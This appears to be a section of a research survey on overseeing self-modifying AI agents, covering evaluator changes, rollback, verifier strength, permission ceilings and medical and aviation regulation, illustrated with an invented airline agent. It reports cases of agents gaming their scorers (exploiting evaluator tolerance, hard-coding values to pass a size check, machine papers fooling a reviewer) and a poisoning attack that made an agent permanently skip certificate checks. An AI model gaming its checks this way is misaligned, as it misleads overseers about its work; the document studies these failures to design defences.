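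The paper-writing experiments support the objection to fixed tests more directly. In a run with a fixed reviewer, the writer got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer guide it. Another reviewer accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The anchor could not expose this bias because it contained only human papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them as well as for agreeing with the human decisions. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. The researchers could build this test only after the writers had produced papers that fooled a reviewer.

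The anchor also limits what the evaluators can learn. In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues argue that the criterion must always include some ground truth, because the evaluators could drift without it. A biased anchor would pass its bias on to each new evaluator. The design answers the objection to a complete platform, but it still needs a small, trustworthy set of examples before the search begins.

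### Harder problems with the same proof checker

The tests can also become harder without any change in what counts as success. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and working methods, but the checker, scoring and rules for changing the benchmark stayed in a protected program. That program rechecked each finished proof and rejected any that left a step unproved or changed the theorem.

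The benchmark always contained 76 problems at three levels, from one-step exercises to university competition problems. The first agent solved about half of the exercises and none of the hardest problems. After each generation, the program applied a fixed rule:

- If the best agent solved no more than 30% of the benchmark, nothing changed.
- Otherwise, the program retired up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved.
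- It replaced each one with a problem from the next level if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level, and with another from the same level if not.

New problems counted as unsolved until an agent tried them, so each replacement lowered the measured success rate, and the benchmark could not become much harder all at once.

To compare scores across generations, the program ran the best agent on both the old and the new benchmark. If the agent scored 40% on the old one and 32% on the new one, the program multiplied later scores by 40/32, or 1.25. An agent that solved 36% of the new benchmark would get an adjusted score of 45%. This adjustment assumes that the new problems are harder for every agent by the same proportion. Any error carries over into later adjustments, and by the fifteenth generation the multiplier had reached 3.17.

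On 244 separate problems, the first agent solved 12.7%, the best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%, and the best agent from the run with a growing benchmark solved 45.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of pressure in the fixed run, where later agents mostly made small changes around problems they could already solve.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers did only one run of each kind, and they tested nine agents from the growing run but only two from the fixed run, which gave the growing run more chances to produce a high score. One agent from the growing run had already reached 38.9% in the second generation, when the multiplier was only 1.11 and at most a few problems had changed, so early luck could explain much of the advantage. The experiment is better evidence that a benchmark can grow while the standard of correctness stays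 outside the agents' control.

The airline could copy part of this method. A program can check refund amounts against the fare rules however complicated the booking becomes, so those tests can get harder while the scoring stays the same. But there is no equivalent of Lean for checking consent, so someone has to decide whether "that sounds fine" answers a question about the price or approves a cancellation.

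### Repairing a test that reality contradicts

A developer may also discover that the scoring is wrong. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a system repair its evaluator under narrow conditions. A small language model could either solve a task or edit parts of its harness, including the local evaluator that scored its attempts during training. A second evaluator, which the model could not edit, supplied the real result.

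The system consulted the real evaluator only between phases of training. When the real and local evaluators disagreed about a solution, the system stored it as a test case. It accepted an edit to the local evaluator only if the edit resolved more of the stored disagreements and left correct verdicts unchanged. If there was no disagreement, the model gained nothing by editing its evaluator.

In one task, the model had to pack circles into a square without overlaps. The first local evaluator did not check for overlaps or for circles outside the square, and the model found an invalid solution that scored 35.46 locally but had a true score of 0. The model then added both checks, and the two scores agreed at 2.607. Later it found solutions that exploited the local evaluator's tolerance of 10⁻⁸, when the task required 10⁻¹². After a second repair, the scores agreed again, and the final result of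 2.635983 matched the best result from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

This is the strongest case for starting with an imperfect internal test. Nobody had to foresee the tolerance problem, because a wrong result exposed it. But the real evaluator was exact and available from the start, and the missing checks were simple. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the stored cases does not guarantee agreement on future ones. They also kept the evaluator fixed in their experiment on financial trading signals, because they consider such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

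The airline might get its real results from complaints and disputed cancellations. If the agent passes a test chat but a customer in the same situation complains that she never agreed, the airline has a discrepancy to investigate. It would learn less about the opposite error, because good instructions that a test wrongly rejects never reach a customer and so produce no real results to compare with the test. To find these errors, the airline would also need staff to review some of the rejected instructions.

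### Who may change the test

In these experiments the evaluators or their tasks changed, but the agents never had the final say over the change. A fixed program decided, using human judgments, a proof checker or an exact measurement that the agents could not alter. The objection to fixed tests therefore does not justify giving the system authority over its evaluator. The system can suggest or even write a new test, as long as someone or something outside its control decides whether to adopt it. Pu and colleagues describe one system, L3M, in which whoever controls the specifications and evaluation criteria must be separately authorised and cannot be the optimiser.

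New tests need screening even when they come from outside the system. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers added poisoned tasks to a benchmark for self-modifying coding agents. The tasks used websites with untrusted security certificates, and an agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

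Pu and colleagues propose judging a change in the evaluator by scoring the same frozen candidates with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference. Because the candidates are fixed, any difference between the old and new evaluators' scores must come from the evaluators or from chance. Comparing those scores is not enough to determine which evaluator is right, so the check also needs the reference.

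Suppose the airline wants to replace its booking-log script with a new evaluator that also judges whether the customer gave consent. As a reference, the airline uses conversations that trained staff have marked and the agent has never seen. The invented figures below show each candidate's gain or loss against the current agent, in percentage points. Each evaluator accepts any candidate with a gain.

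| Candidate | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Protected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, accept | +4, accept | +5, better |
| B | +5, accept | −3, reject | −4, worse |
| C | −1, reject | +6, accept | +4, better |
| D | −2, reject | +3, accept | −6, worse |

The new evaluator changes three decisions. It is right to reject B and accept C, but wrong to accept D. Overall, the old evaluator is right about two candidates and the new one about three. Without the reference, the airline would see only that the new evaluator accepted three candidates instead of two. This could mean that it finds more improvements or that it is more lenient.

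The airline should not adopt the new evaluator on this evidence. D is the most harmful of the four candidates, so the new evaluator's one mistake could do more harm than the old evaluator's mistakes. Staff should read D's conversations first. They might find that the new evaluator counts "yes, that's my booking" as consent to cancel it, and they could correct that error before repeating the check on other candidates. Two correct changes out of three could also be luck. If the new evaluator were right in three-quarters of all disagreements, the airline would need about two dozen changed decisions to have a good chance of showing that the new evaluator was better.

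Pu and colleagues present the check as a research direction and report no trial of it. The check also depends on how well the reference covers the change. If none of the marked conversations involved an upgrade, the airline would learn nothing about how the new evaluator handles upgrades. Each use of the reference reveals a little about it, as with any hidden test, so the airline should save it for changes to the evaluator and for occasional audits.

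### What to build first

The airline therefore needs two things before its agent may approve its own changes. The first is a reference set that the agent cannot read or edit. This set can be small. It could start with the 150 or so clearly approved bookings needed to catch a small loss, and a random sample of other conversations that staff have marked for consent and correct refunds.

The second is a written rule for changing the tests. The agent and the staff may both propose new cases, but only a named person outside the team that maintains the agent may admit them. When the evaluator changes, the airline rescores the current agent and recent candidates instead of comparing old scores with new ones. Any statistical guarantee, such as that of the Statistical Gödel Machine, must also start again. Old cases stay in the reference unless the airline's policy has changed or the staff made a mistake,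 and the person who removes a case records why.

The airline can wait to add upgrades and group bookings until the agent starts to handle them, and harder conversations until the easy ones no longer distinguish one version from another. This is much less than a complete platform, but more than a contract that the agent writes and revises alone. The airline can run all of it, because the experiments required only technical independence. The main reason to involve another organisation is that a company under pressure to release a product might not follow its own rule, which the experiments do not test.

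Some tests must be run before the failure they check for has ever happened. The airline can restore a wrongly cancelled booking and learn from the mistake, but it should test whether the agent might publish passengers' passport details before the agent has a chance to do so.

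## Can the order depend on how easily a change is undone?

The airline can restore the old instructions, but it can't make a leaked passport number secret again. This suggests a compromise between the two orders, in which the agent could approve easily undone changes from the start while other changes wait for a person or an independent evaluator.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, an October 2026 paper by De Wang and Peng Qi of the software company Uniphore, turns this idea into a rule for platforms that improve their own agents. A change that no person wrote may go live without human approval only if two conditions hold:

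- The platform has kept the old version, so it can undo the change by writing that version back.
- Someone has measured how well the verifier (the program or model that approves changes) agrees with a trusted reference, and the agreement is high enough.

If either is unknown, the platform rejects the change and records what is missing so that a person can decide. Their example is an instruction to confirm before any cancellation, which is almost the same as the airline's new rule.

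### Measuring agreement and recovery

Wang and Qi define verifier strength, σ, as the Matthews correlation between the verdicts of the verifier and the reference on the same conversations. Let a be the number that both pass, d the number that both fail, f the number that only the verifier passes and r the number that only the reference passes. Then

σ = (ad − fr) / √[(a + f)(a + r)(d + f)(d + r)]

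Perfect agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement scores −1. A verifier that approves everything scores 0, even if it is right 90% of the time because nine in ten conversations are good.

They measured a language-model judge on 80 simulated airline conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They compared its verdicts with a reference that mostly checked whether the final booking database matched the correct one. The judge and the reference both passed 30 conversations and both failed 38. The judge alone passed four and the reference alone passed eight, so σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46), or about 0.70. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00, because all four wrong approvals came from one task and all eight wrong rejections came from two.

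Recovery depends first on whether the old version still exists. If it doesn't, the system has to write a second change that reverses the first, and the verifier that approved the mistake must also approve the repair. Two measurements on a fixed set of tasks show how much an undo achieves. Restoration fidelity is the share of tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change. The blast radius is the share whose outcome differed while the change was live. To measure chance variation, Wang and Qi ran the unchanged agent twice. Its fidelity was 0.95 and its blast radius 0.08, so only a lower fidelity or a higher blast radius counts as an effect of a change.

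The rule gives a two-by-two matrix:

| | Old version kept | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier strength measured and high enough** | No human approval needed: edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills | Human approval |
| **Verifier strength low or unmeasured** | Human approval: weight updates | Human approval: retraining with no saved copy |

Weight updates need approval even though the platform keeps the old weights and can switch back to them. They need it because the verifier is a language-model judge of a kind that had already failed on the same platform. Under this rule, a developer can't skip evaluation just because a change is easy to undo.

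### A gate that failed silently

Before Uniphore's platform retrains a model, a language model scores the training examples for diversity. The scoring model is instructed to reward a wide range of starting tasks and to penalise a set in which a few tasks supply most of the examples. Wang and Qi varied only this imbalance. Although the diversity check had never reported an error, the platform's judge model returned 0.250 in all 40 runs with three starting tasks, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four-fifths. It returned the same score when they deleted every mention of imbalance.

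The score did not change with imbalance in nine of the 37 configurations tested. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. A comparison on identical inputs shows that the model was at fault, because both larger models changed their scores as the imbalance grew. The count alone doesn't show this, since the small model was used in 33 of the 37 configurations. Wang and Qi go too far in describing such a gate as approving anything, because the small judge did respond to imbalance when the examples came from six starting tasks. This inconsistency makes the failure harder to notice, since the gate could pass a spot check on one set of examples and miss the same fault in the next.

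Testing this by deleting the relevant information took only 40 calls here. The airline could remove the customers' replies from its test chats and see whether the judge still finds consent. If it does, its verdict doesn't depend on what customers say. The remedy can be as simple as rewording the instruction. When Wang and Qi replaced the general instruction with a numerical limit, the judge applied it in all 30 runs, while the original wording had never produced a score that low. A measurement of strength stops being valid when the model, the prompt or the way of requesting a score changes.

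### What the undo restored

Restoring a saved prompt gave a fidelity of 0.95, the same as for the unchanged agent, which is unsurprising because the text was identical. Wang and Qi then hid the old prompt and had the system write an undo. Three attempts reached 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the unchanged agent on those tasks. The verifier rejected all three, so a real platform would have had to keep the change. But the attempts were close rewrites of one another, so they effectively tested only one kind of undo.

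They also put three accepted changes into use on 50 tasks. On average, these altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Successes turned into failures 20 times and failures into successes 18 times, so the average score barely moved. An airline that watched only its average score would have noticed almost no change, even though about one customer in six got a different result, and restoring the old prompt afterward would not have changed those results.

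The experiments did not establish that weaker verifiers choose worse changes. Wang and Qi made verifiers of known strength by reversing some of the reference's verdicts at random. As σ fell from 1 to 0, the loss from choosing a worse candidate rose from zero to 6.7 percentage points, but the trend was not statistically significant and did not appear in a second domain, retail. They estimate that a clear answer would need about 220 test tasks instead of 20. They therefore set no general minimum for σ. They tested only prompt edits, so the places of tools, skills and weights in the matrix follow from the definitions. They also excluded misaligned agents, which might try to fool the verifier or hide a change from the rollback.

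Two verifiers can also have similar strength but make different mistakes. The language-model judge approved 10% of bad conversations and rejected 21% of good ones. A program that compared the agent's actions with a model answer had almost the same strength, 0.67, but approved 21% of bad conversations and rejected 12% of good ones. Only wrong approvals let bad changes through, so Wang and Qi suggest limiting them separately. To show that the wrong-approval rate is at most 5%, the airline would need about 59 different tasks that the reference fails, with no wrong approvals among them.

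### Who measures the verifier?

A verifier's measured strength means little if the reference checks the wrong thing. For 76 of the 80 conversations, Wang and Qi's reference was only the database comparison, which, like the scoring in AppSci-Bench, does not check for consent. A judge could agree perfectly with this reference and still miss the fault that the confirmation rule is supposed to fix.

References also contain plain errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, but the benchmark fails an agent that answers correctly, because it requires the answer to contain 1628, a total that includes reservations the customer asked to cancel.

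In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the official verifiers of several benchmarks before using their verdicts. A verifier had to accept a known good solution, accept some attempts and reject others, and give the same verdict in repeated runs. On some benchmarks they also deleted individual checks to see whether any test case detected the deletion, and they reviewed unexpected verdicts by hand. Human review alone does not seem to be enough. In an example they cite, developers had screened all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but a year later researchers found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong patches.

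The airline's staff can apply the same checks to the conversations they marked for consent. This makes the reference technically independent of the agent, but the airline could still choose easy conversations or define consent generously. An outside auditor could add some organisational independence by marking a random sample of the airline's real chats and comparing the verdicts. This could happen long before anyone has built a complete outside platform.

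### Checks in place of a person

*Infinity Machine* describes a research agent that edits its own harness, with automatic checks replacing human approval in stages. The agents see a public score for their solutions, but where a task has hidden data, a private score that no agent sees decides the result. When the system edits its own prompts, tools or notes, a protected program called the kernel compares the edited version with the current one on two sets of tasks. The edit fails if the score on either set drops by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the current version's. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit is held for a person to review.

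Delaying the best results makes sense because a sudden jump can mean that the system has exploited the scoring. In one research task, an agent had to build the smallest possible model that could add two numbers. It seemed to cut the model from five adjustable values to one in two and a half minutes, but it had only rewritten four of the values as fixed constants, which the scorer did not count.

Only one self-written edit reached the kernel's gate. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. The review of large gains has therefore not been tested on self-written edits, and there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself.

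An agent may also write the evaluator for a new research task, and a person normally has to approve it. In autonomous mode, three checks replace that approval:

1. The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers.
2. Another agent looks for invalid solutions that the evaluator would accept, and the kernel tests each one.
3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the evaluator writes its own and checks the final result.

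In the first of three autonomous runs, the auditing agent found that the record to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery. In the second run, all three checks missed that the scoring was reversed. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The evaluator scored a solution with 186 comparisons at 1.0 and the record at 0.455, and it would have scored a new record of 179 at only 0.364. The checks tested whether the evaluator accepted valid solutions, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. Human approval might not have caught this either, since the operator had reversed a score on another task and noticed only after launching it. One person ran the whole project, so even the blind check at the end was independent only in a technical sense.

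### Letting permission grow

A developer could start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent proves reliable. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes four levels for each skill. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews, then prepares actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, an agent moves up only if the rate at which people correct it is low and falling, and a person authorises the promotion. Demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting errors to find out. Their small pilot measured draft quality, so it doesn't show whether these rules promote the right agents.

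Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object to letting good performance raise the upper limit of an agent's power, because an agent that produces its own test results and work history would partly control its own promotion. In their model, a person sets a ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent receives only P ∩ B, the part of the proposed permissions P that falls inside the ceiling. If the airline's ceiling is a refund of €200, a thousand successful chats cannot raise it to €500. Some changes, such as a new model, may also cancel the permission, and any change to the verifier or the rollback procedure needs approval from outside the agent's control, which a manager at the airline could give.

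They prove that the agent can never exceed the ceiling if a protected monitor checks every action and never underestimates an action's effects. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will make good decisions within the ceiling, and it could still cancel the wrong booking without exceeding any limit. An agent's permissions may also need to shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that has passed its tests under normal conditions but needs human approval again during a market disruption.

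*AllPath* (2026), by Tian Zhang and Meng Li, reports a live trial with simulated money and real market prices. Every night a trading agent reviewed its day and proposed changes to its own strategies. For two and a half weeks, Zhang approved or rejected each proposal from these reviews, accepting four of six after a median wait of 8.8 hours. One accepted change fixed a set of limits that had never applied because they were written as percentages where the system expected decimals.

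For the next five weeks, such changes went live within about two minutes if they passed automatic checks. All 56 passed, but that doesn't show that the changes were good, because the checks examined only whether a proposal was well formed, started from the current version and left the agent's permissions alone. The agent added 19 trading rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, though removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad. Those removals took a median of eight days, even though the old versions were on file throughout. A large fall in the account's value would have brought back human approval, but that never happened, so this safeguard is untested.

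LinkedIn uses a similar approach with real customers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that usually revises its prompts once a week and discards any that break fixed business rules. It tests the rest before a gradual release, and the company tries new ways of working in low-traffic services first. In a two-week trial, the system completed 66.6% of cancellation requests without human help, compared with 61.9% for the old agent. The trial compared whole systems, so it doesn't show what the gradual release contributed. The completion rate would also miss the airline's problem, because an agent that cancels without asking would still count as completing the cancellation without human help. LinkedIn's judge matched human labels on 87% of 100 chats, which is simple agreement, not a correlation.

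### What an undo leaves behind

Even changes to the harness can be hard to reverse. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, had a language model write 600 changes to a simulated harness, each with its own undo procedure, and tested the procedures from many starting states. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 failed the undo test. None of the 197 was a simple change of settings. Other kinds of change included altering the order in which parts of the harness handled a request and opening connections that the undo had to close. With a larger set of undo commands and full knowledge of the earlier state, a program could reverse 191 of the 197. Most of the failures therefore came from missing records or commands, which a developer can look for before accepting a change.

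A change is harder to undo once later changes depend on it. Suppose the airline's agent writes a note on Monday that "fine" always counts as consent, and on Tuesday builds a booking tool based on that note. If staff delete the note on Wednesday, the tool will still treat "fine" as consent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites research on deliberate attacks, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through a learned skill persisted after the poisoned records were deleted. The rate for honest mistakes may be very different, but they can persist in the same way. The airline could restore the complete version from before Monday, but it would lose every good change made since. Alternatively, it could record which changes drew on which and retest those that depended on the note. If performance declines because too many rules have accumulated, as it did in AppWorld, there may be no single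 change to undo.

### Where the airline could start

Wang and Qi classify changes by the part of the agent they affect, so every edit to a tool definition that has a saved copy belongs in the same cell of their matrix. This is too coarse for the airline, because an edit that misplaces the decimal point in a refund could cost the airline thousands of euros before anyone restores the old definition. The airline should also consider what a bad change could do while it is in use.

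| Change | What the airline can restore | What can test it | Who decides at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explicit yes before cancelling | The old instructions and most bookings | The booking log, and a judge measured against staff-marked chats | The gate, for a small share of chats |
| Correct a note about baggage fees | The old note, if nothing depends on the new one | The published fees | The gate |
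| Change how the agent pays refunds | The old tool, but not always the money | Simulated refunds checked against the fare rules | A person |
| Train new weights | The old weights | Tests across all of the agent's work | A person, until such tests exist |
| Give the agent access to passport details | Nothing, once a stranger has seen them | Independent attempts to extract them | A person, after those attempts have failed |
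| Change the tests, the booking log or the rollback procedure | Perhaps nothing, if the records are wrong | A reference outside the agent's control | A person outside the agent's team |

The first two changes could start under an internal contract as soon as the airline has measured its verifier. Releasing a change to a small share of chats limits the harm that undoing it cannot repair. Suppose the airline handles 1,000 chats a day, a new instruction alters 17% of outcomes, and staff take eight days to find a problem, as in AllPath. If the instruction applies to every chat, it will change about 1,360 outcomes, perhaps half of them for the worse. If it applies to 5% of chats, it will change about 68. But the airline would learn more slowly, because at 50 chats a day it would need at least three days to collect the 150 approved bookings that could reveal a small loss.

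Passport details are different because a single failure in a small release could do permanent harm. The airline therefore needs the independent test before release, even if the agent has handled thousands of cancellations well. The case for having another organisation run the test is that the airline benefits from an early release, while passengers bear most of the harm from a leak.

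## In what order do medical and aviation regulators approve changing software?

Patients and air passengers bear most of the harm when a company releases a faulty product. In the United States, many medical devices and all airliner designs therefore need an outside authority's approval before the public uses them. Software complicates this because a company may want to change it every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure in which it approves the tests for such changes in advance and the company runs them.

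### Approving the plan before the changes

A device maker normally has to send the FDA a new marketing submission (an application to sell the device) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the maker instead include a predetermined change control plan in an earlier submission. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts the plan should contain for devices that use AI. The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same parts. The last column below gives an invented equivalent for the airline.

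| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | What the airline might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether a person or the software installs them | Edits to the instructions on cancellations and baggage fees, at most one a night, installed by the gate |
| Modification protocol | For each change, the data, the retraining method, the tests with pass criteria fixed in advance, and the release procedure | The test chats, the staff-marked reference, the largest loss allowed, and release to 5% of chats first |
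| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together | What happens if a new rule about consent meets a new rule about refunds |

Under the 2024 text, the maker should keep test data separate from training data and generally collect the two at different sites. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not install the change. The maker may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. An outside reviewer should watch how often the maker retests, because each repeat gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck.

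ContaCT, a program that looks for signs of a blocked large blood vessel in brain scans and alerts a specialist, illustrates what such a plan might cover. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as a fixed program, before such plans existed. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that it detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. Its maker might now want to retrain it on more images, and the FDA considers retraining on the same kind of input suitable for a plan. Teaching it to recognise a different disease would probably not be suitable.

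The FDA's hypothetical examples show when a maker must file a new submission. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, the plan covered a change to a program that recommends ventilator settings, but the maker had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same limits in the current version.

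People who do not answer to the maker therefore approve the contract first, and then the maker's own staff collect the data, run the tests and release the update. The FDA does not run a hidden test of each update, and it does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan when the maker next applies for something. This arrangement differs from the contract-first view, under which the airline would approve its own contract, and from the strong form of platform-first, under which another organisation would have to run the tests.

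An outsider is useful at the first step because a company may want a change for reasons other than improving the product. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have modified products to extend patents, or to make competitors compare their own products against one that keeps changing. A company with such a motive would prefer a lenient definition of "no worse".

### The European rule on continued learning

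The European Union's AI Act follows a similar order. Under *Article 43*, paragraph 4, a high-risk system that has already passed a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes, and gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that could require a new assessment.

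Under the EU AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company could therefore write the plan for changing its system, assess that plan and make the changes, with no review by a separate organisation unless a public authority later inspects the work.

According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the amendment, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment arrangements.

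The rule on continued learning, in Article 43, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 43 is in the fifth. But the rule will have little practical effect until the requirements in the second section apply, because a conformity assessment checks a system against those requirements.

### How small losses add up

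A maker can follow an approved plan exactly and still end up with a worse device. Drug researchers call one version of this problem bio-creep. Each new drug proves not much worse than the previous one, but after several such comparisons the newest may be much worse than the first.

Suppose the airline's agent handles 90% of test chats correctly, and the gate allows each change to lower that score by up to one percentage point. The agent proposes ten changes, of which the first two each add two points and each of the other eight would subtract one. Assume that the airline measures every score perfectly and that a rejected change leaves the agent as it was. The result depends on which earlier version the gate compares each change against.

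| Change | Effect | Score if compared with the latest version | Score if compared with the original | Score if compared with every accepted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | +2 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 3 | −1 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | −1 | 92 | 92 | 93 (rejected) |
| 5 | −1 | 91 | 91 | 93 (rejected) |
| 6 | −1 | 90 | 90 | 93 (rejected) |
| 7 | −1 | 89 | 89 | 93 (rejected) |
| 8 | −1 | 88 | 89 (rejected) | 93 (rejected) |
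| 9 | −1 | 87 | 89 (rejected) | 93 (rejected) |
| 10 | −1 | 86 | 89 (rejected) | 93 (rejected) |

The first gate accepts everything and leaves the agent eight points below its best version. SEAL's sealed audit worked this way, since it allowed a small loss against the current version. The second gate limits the total loss to one point below the original, but it does not protect the gains. Comparing each version with both the original and the latest, as the FDA recommends, would also leave the agent at 89 with this one-point allowance. To keep most of the improvement, the plan would also have to compare each version with the best earlier one.

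Feng and colleagues simulated the problem with software that sorts patients into those who have a disease and those who don't. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Let mₖ be the score on measure k and ε the largest loss allowed. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for a version f if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε for both measures, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one.

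With ε = 0.05, this rule lets a maker trade a loss in one measure for a gain in the other. In one simulation, every proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but both measures fell by 1.25 points after every two accepted proposals.

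They compared six approval policies. One approved every change and another approved none. Two more used a statistical test with a 5% error level each time, one comparing the new version with the latest approved version and the other comparing it with the original. The remaining two required a new version to be acceptable compared with the earlier approved versions as well, and they limited errors over a series of attempts. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, these two policies divide up an error budget, but they recover each share after a fixed number of periods, so the budget doesn't run out. One of them also recovers budget when the software proves better than its previous benchmark.

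The table gives sensitivity in per cent. The first two result columns show the last approved version, and the other two show the average over the whole run, which is lower when a policy delays good updates.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large gain in every proposal (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
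| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Test against the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Test against earlier versions, with an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| The same, with budget earned back by improvement | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| Approve nothing | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

Testing against the latest version allowed a loss of more than seven points when the proposals slowly got worse. Testing against the original prevented that loss but failed in the second simulation, where the original was so poor that a much worse version could beat it once the software had improved. The policies with error budgets did well in both simulations.

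Feng and colleagues conclude that error control does not greatly reduce the ability to approve good updates. This is reasonable in comparison with the simpler tests, which scored about 1.5 to 2.5 points higher in the last two columns. But the stricter policies scored nearly ten points lower during retraining than approving everything did, because they approved only two or three updates rather than 38. All the policies that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but patients tested before then would have had a less accurate device. Approving everything did well in that simulation because retraining on more data nearly always helped, which a maker could not count on in advance.

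The simulations used invented patients, with 50 runs of each case, and mostly assumed the patients stayed the same over time. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, the policy with the error budget approved some versions that looked better during the test but were worse on average. Average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the software was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier procedures guarantee their error rates only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. An airline has this problem every year, because an instruction that works with business travellers in February may fail with families in August.

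Feng and colleagues found that, even under stable conditions, no automatic policy they studied could control errors forever without giving up many good updates. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. For the airline, an outside reviewer could use new conversations to compare the current agent with the original and with its best earlier version, even if every change since the last review had passed.

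### An outside authority that relied on the manufacturer

In aviation, approval by an outside authority did not prevent a fatal design flaw. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, but it delegates part of the work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing had a unit of such employees when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) recounts that the FAA missed the system's flaws during certification in 2015 and 2016. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

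*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), a report by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model of aircraft, and poor communication further hindered the agency's oversight.

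The FAA was organisationally independent and could legally refuse approval, but it depended on the manufacturer for its understanding of the software. An outside laboratory would be in the same position if it approved the airline's agent based on the airline's own safety report, without finding out what the agent could now do.

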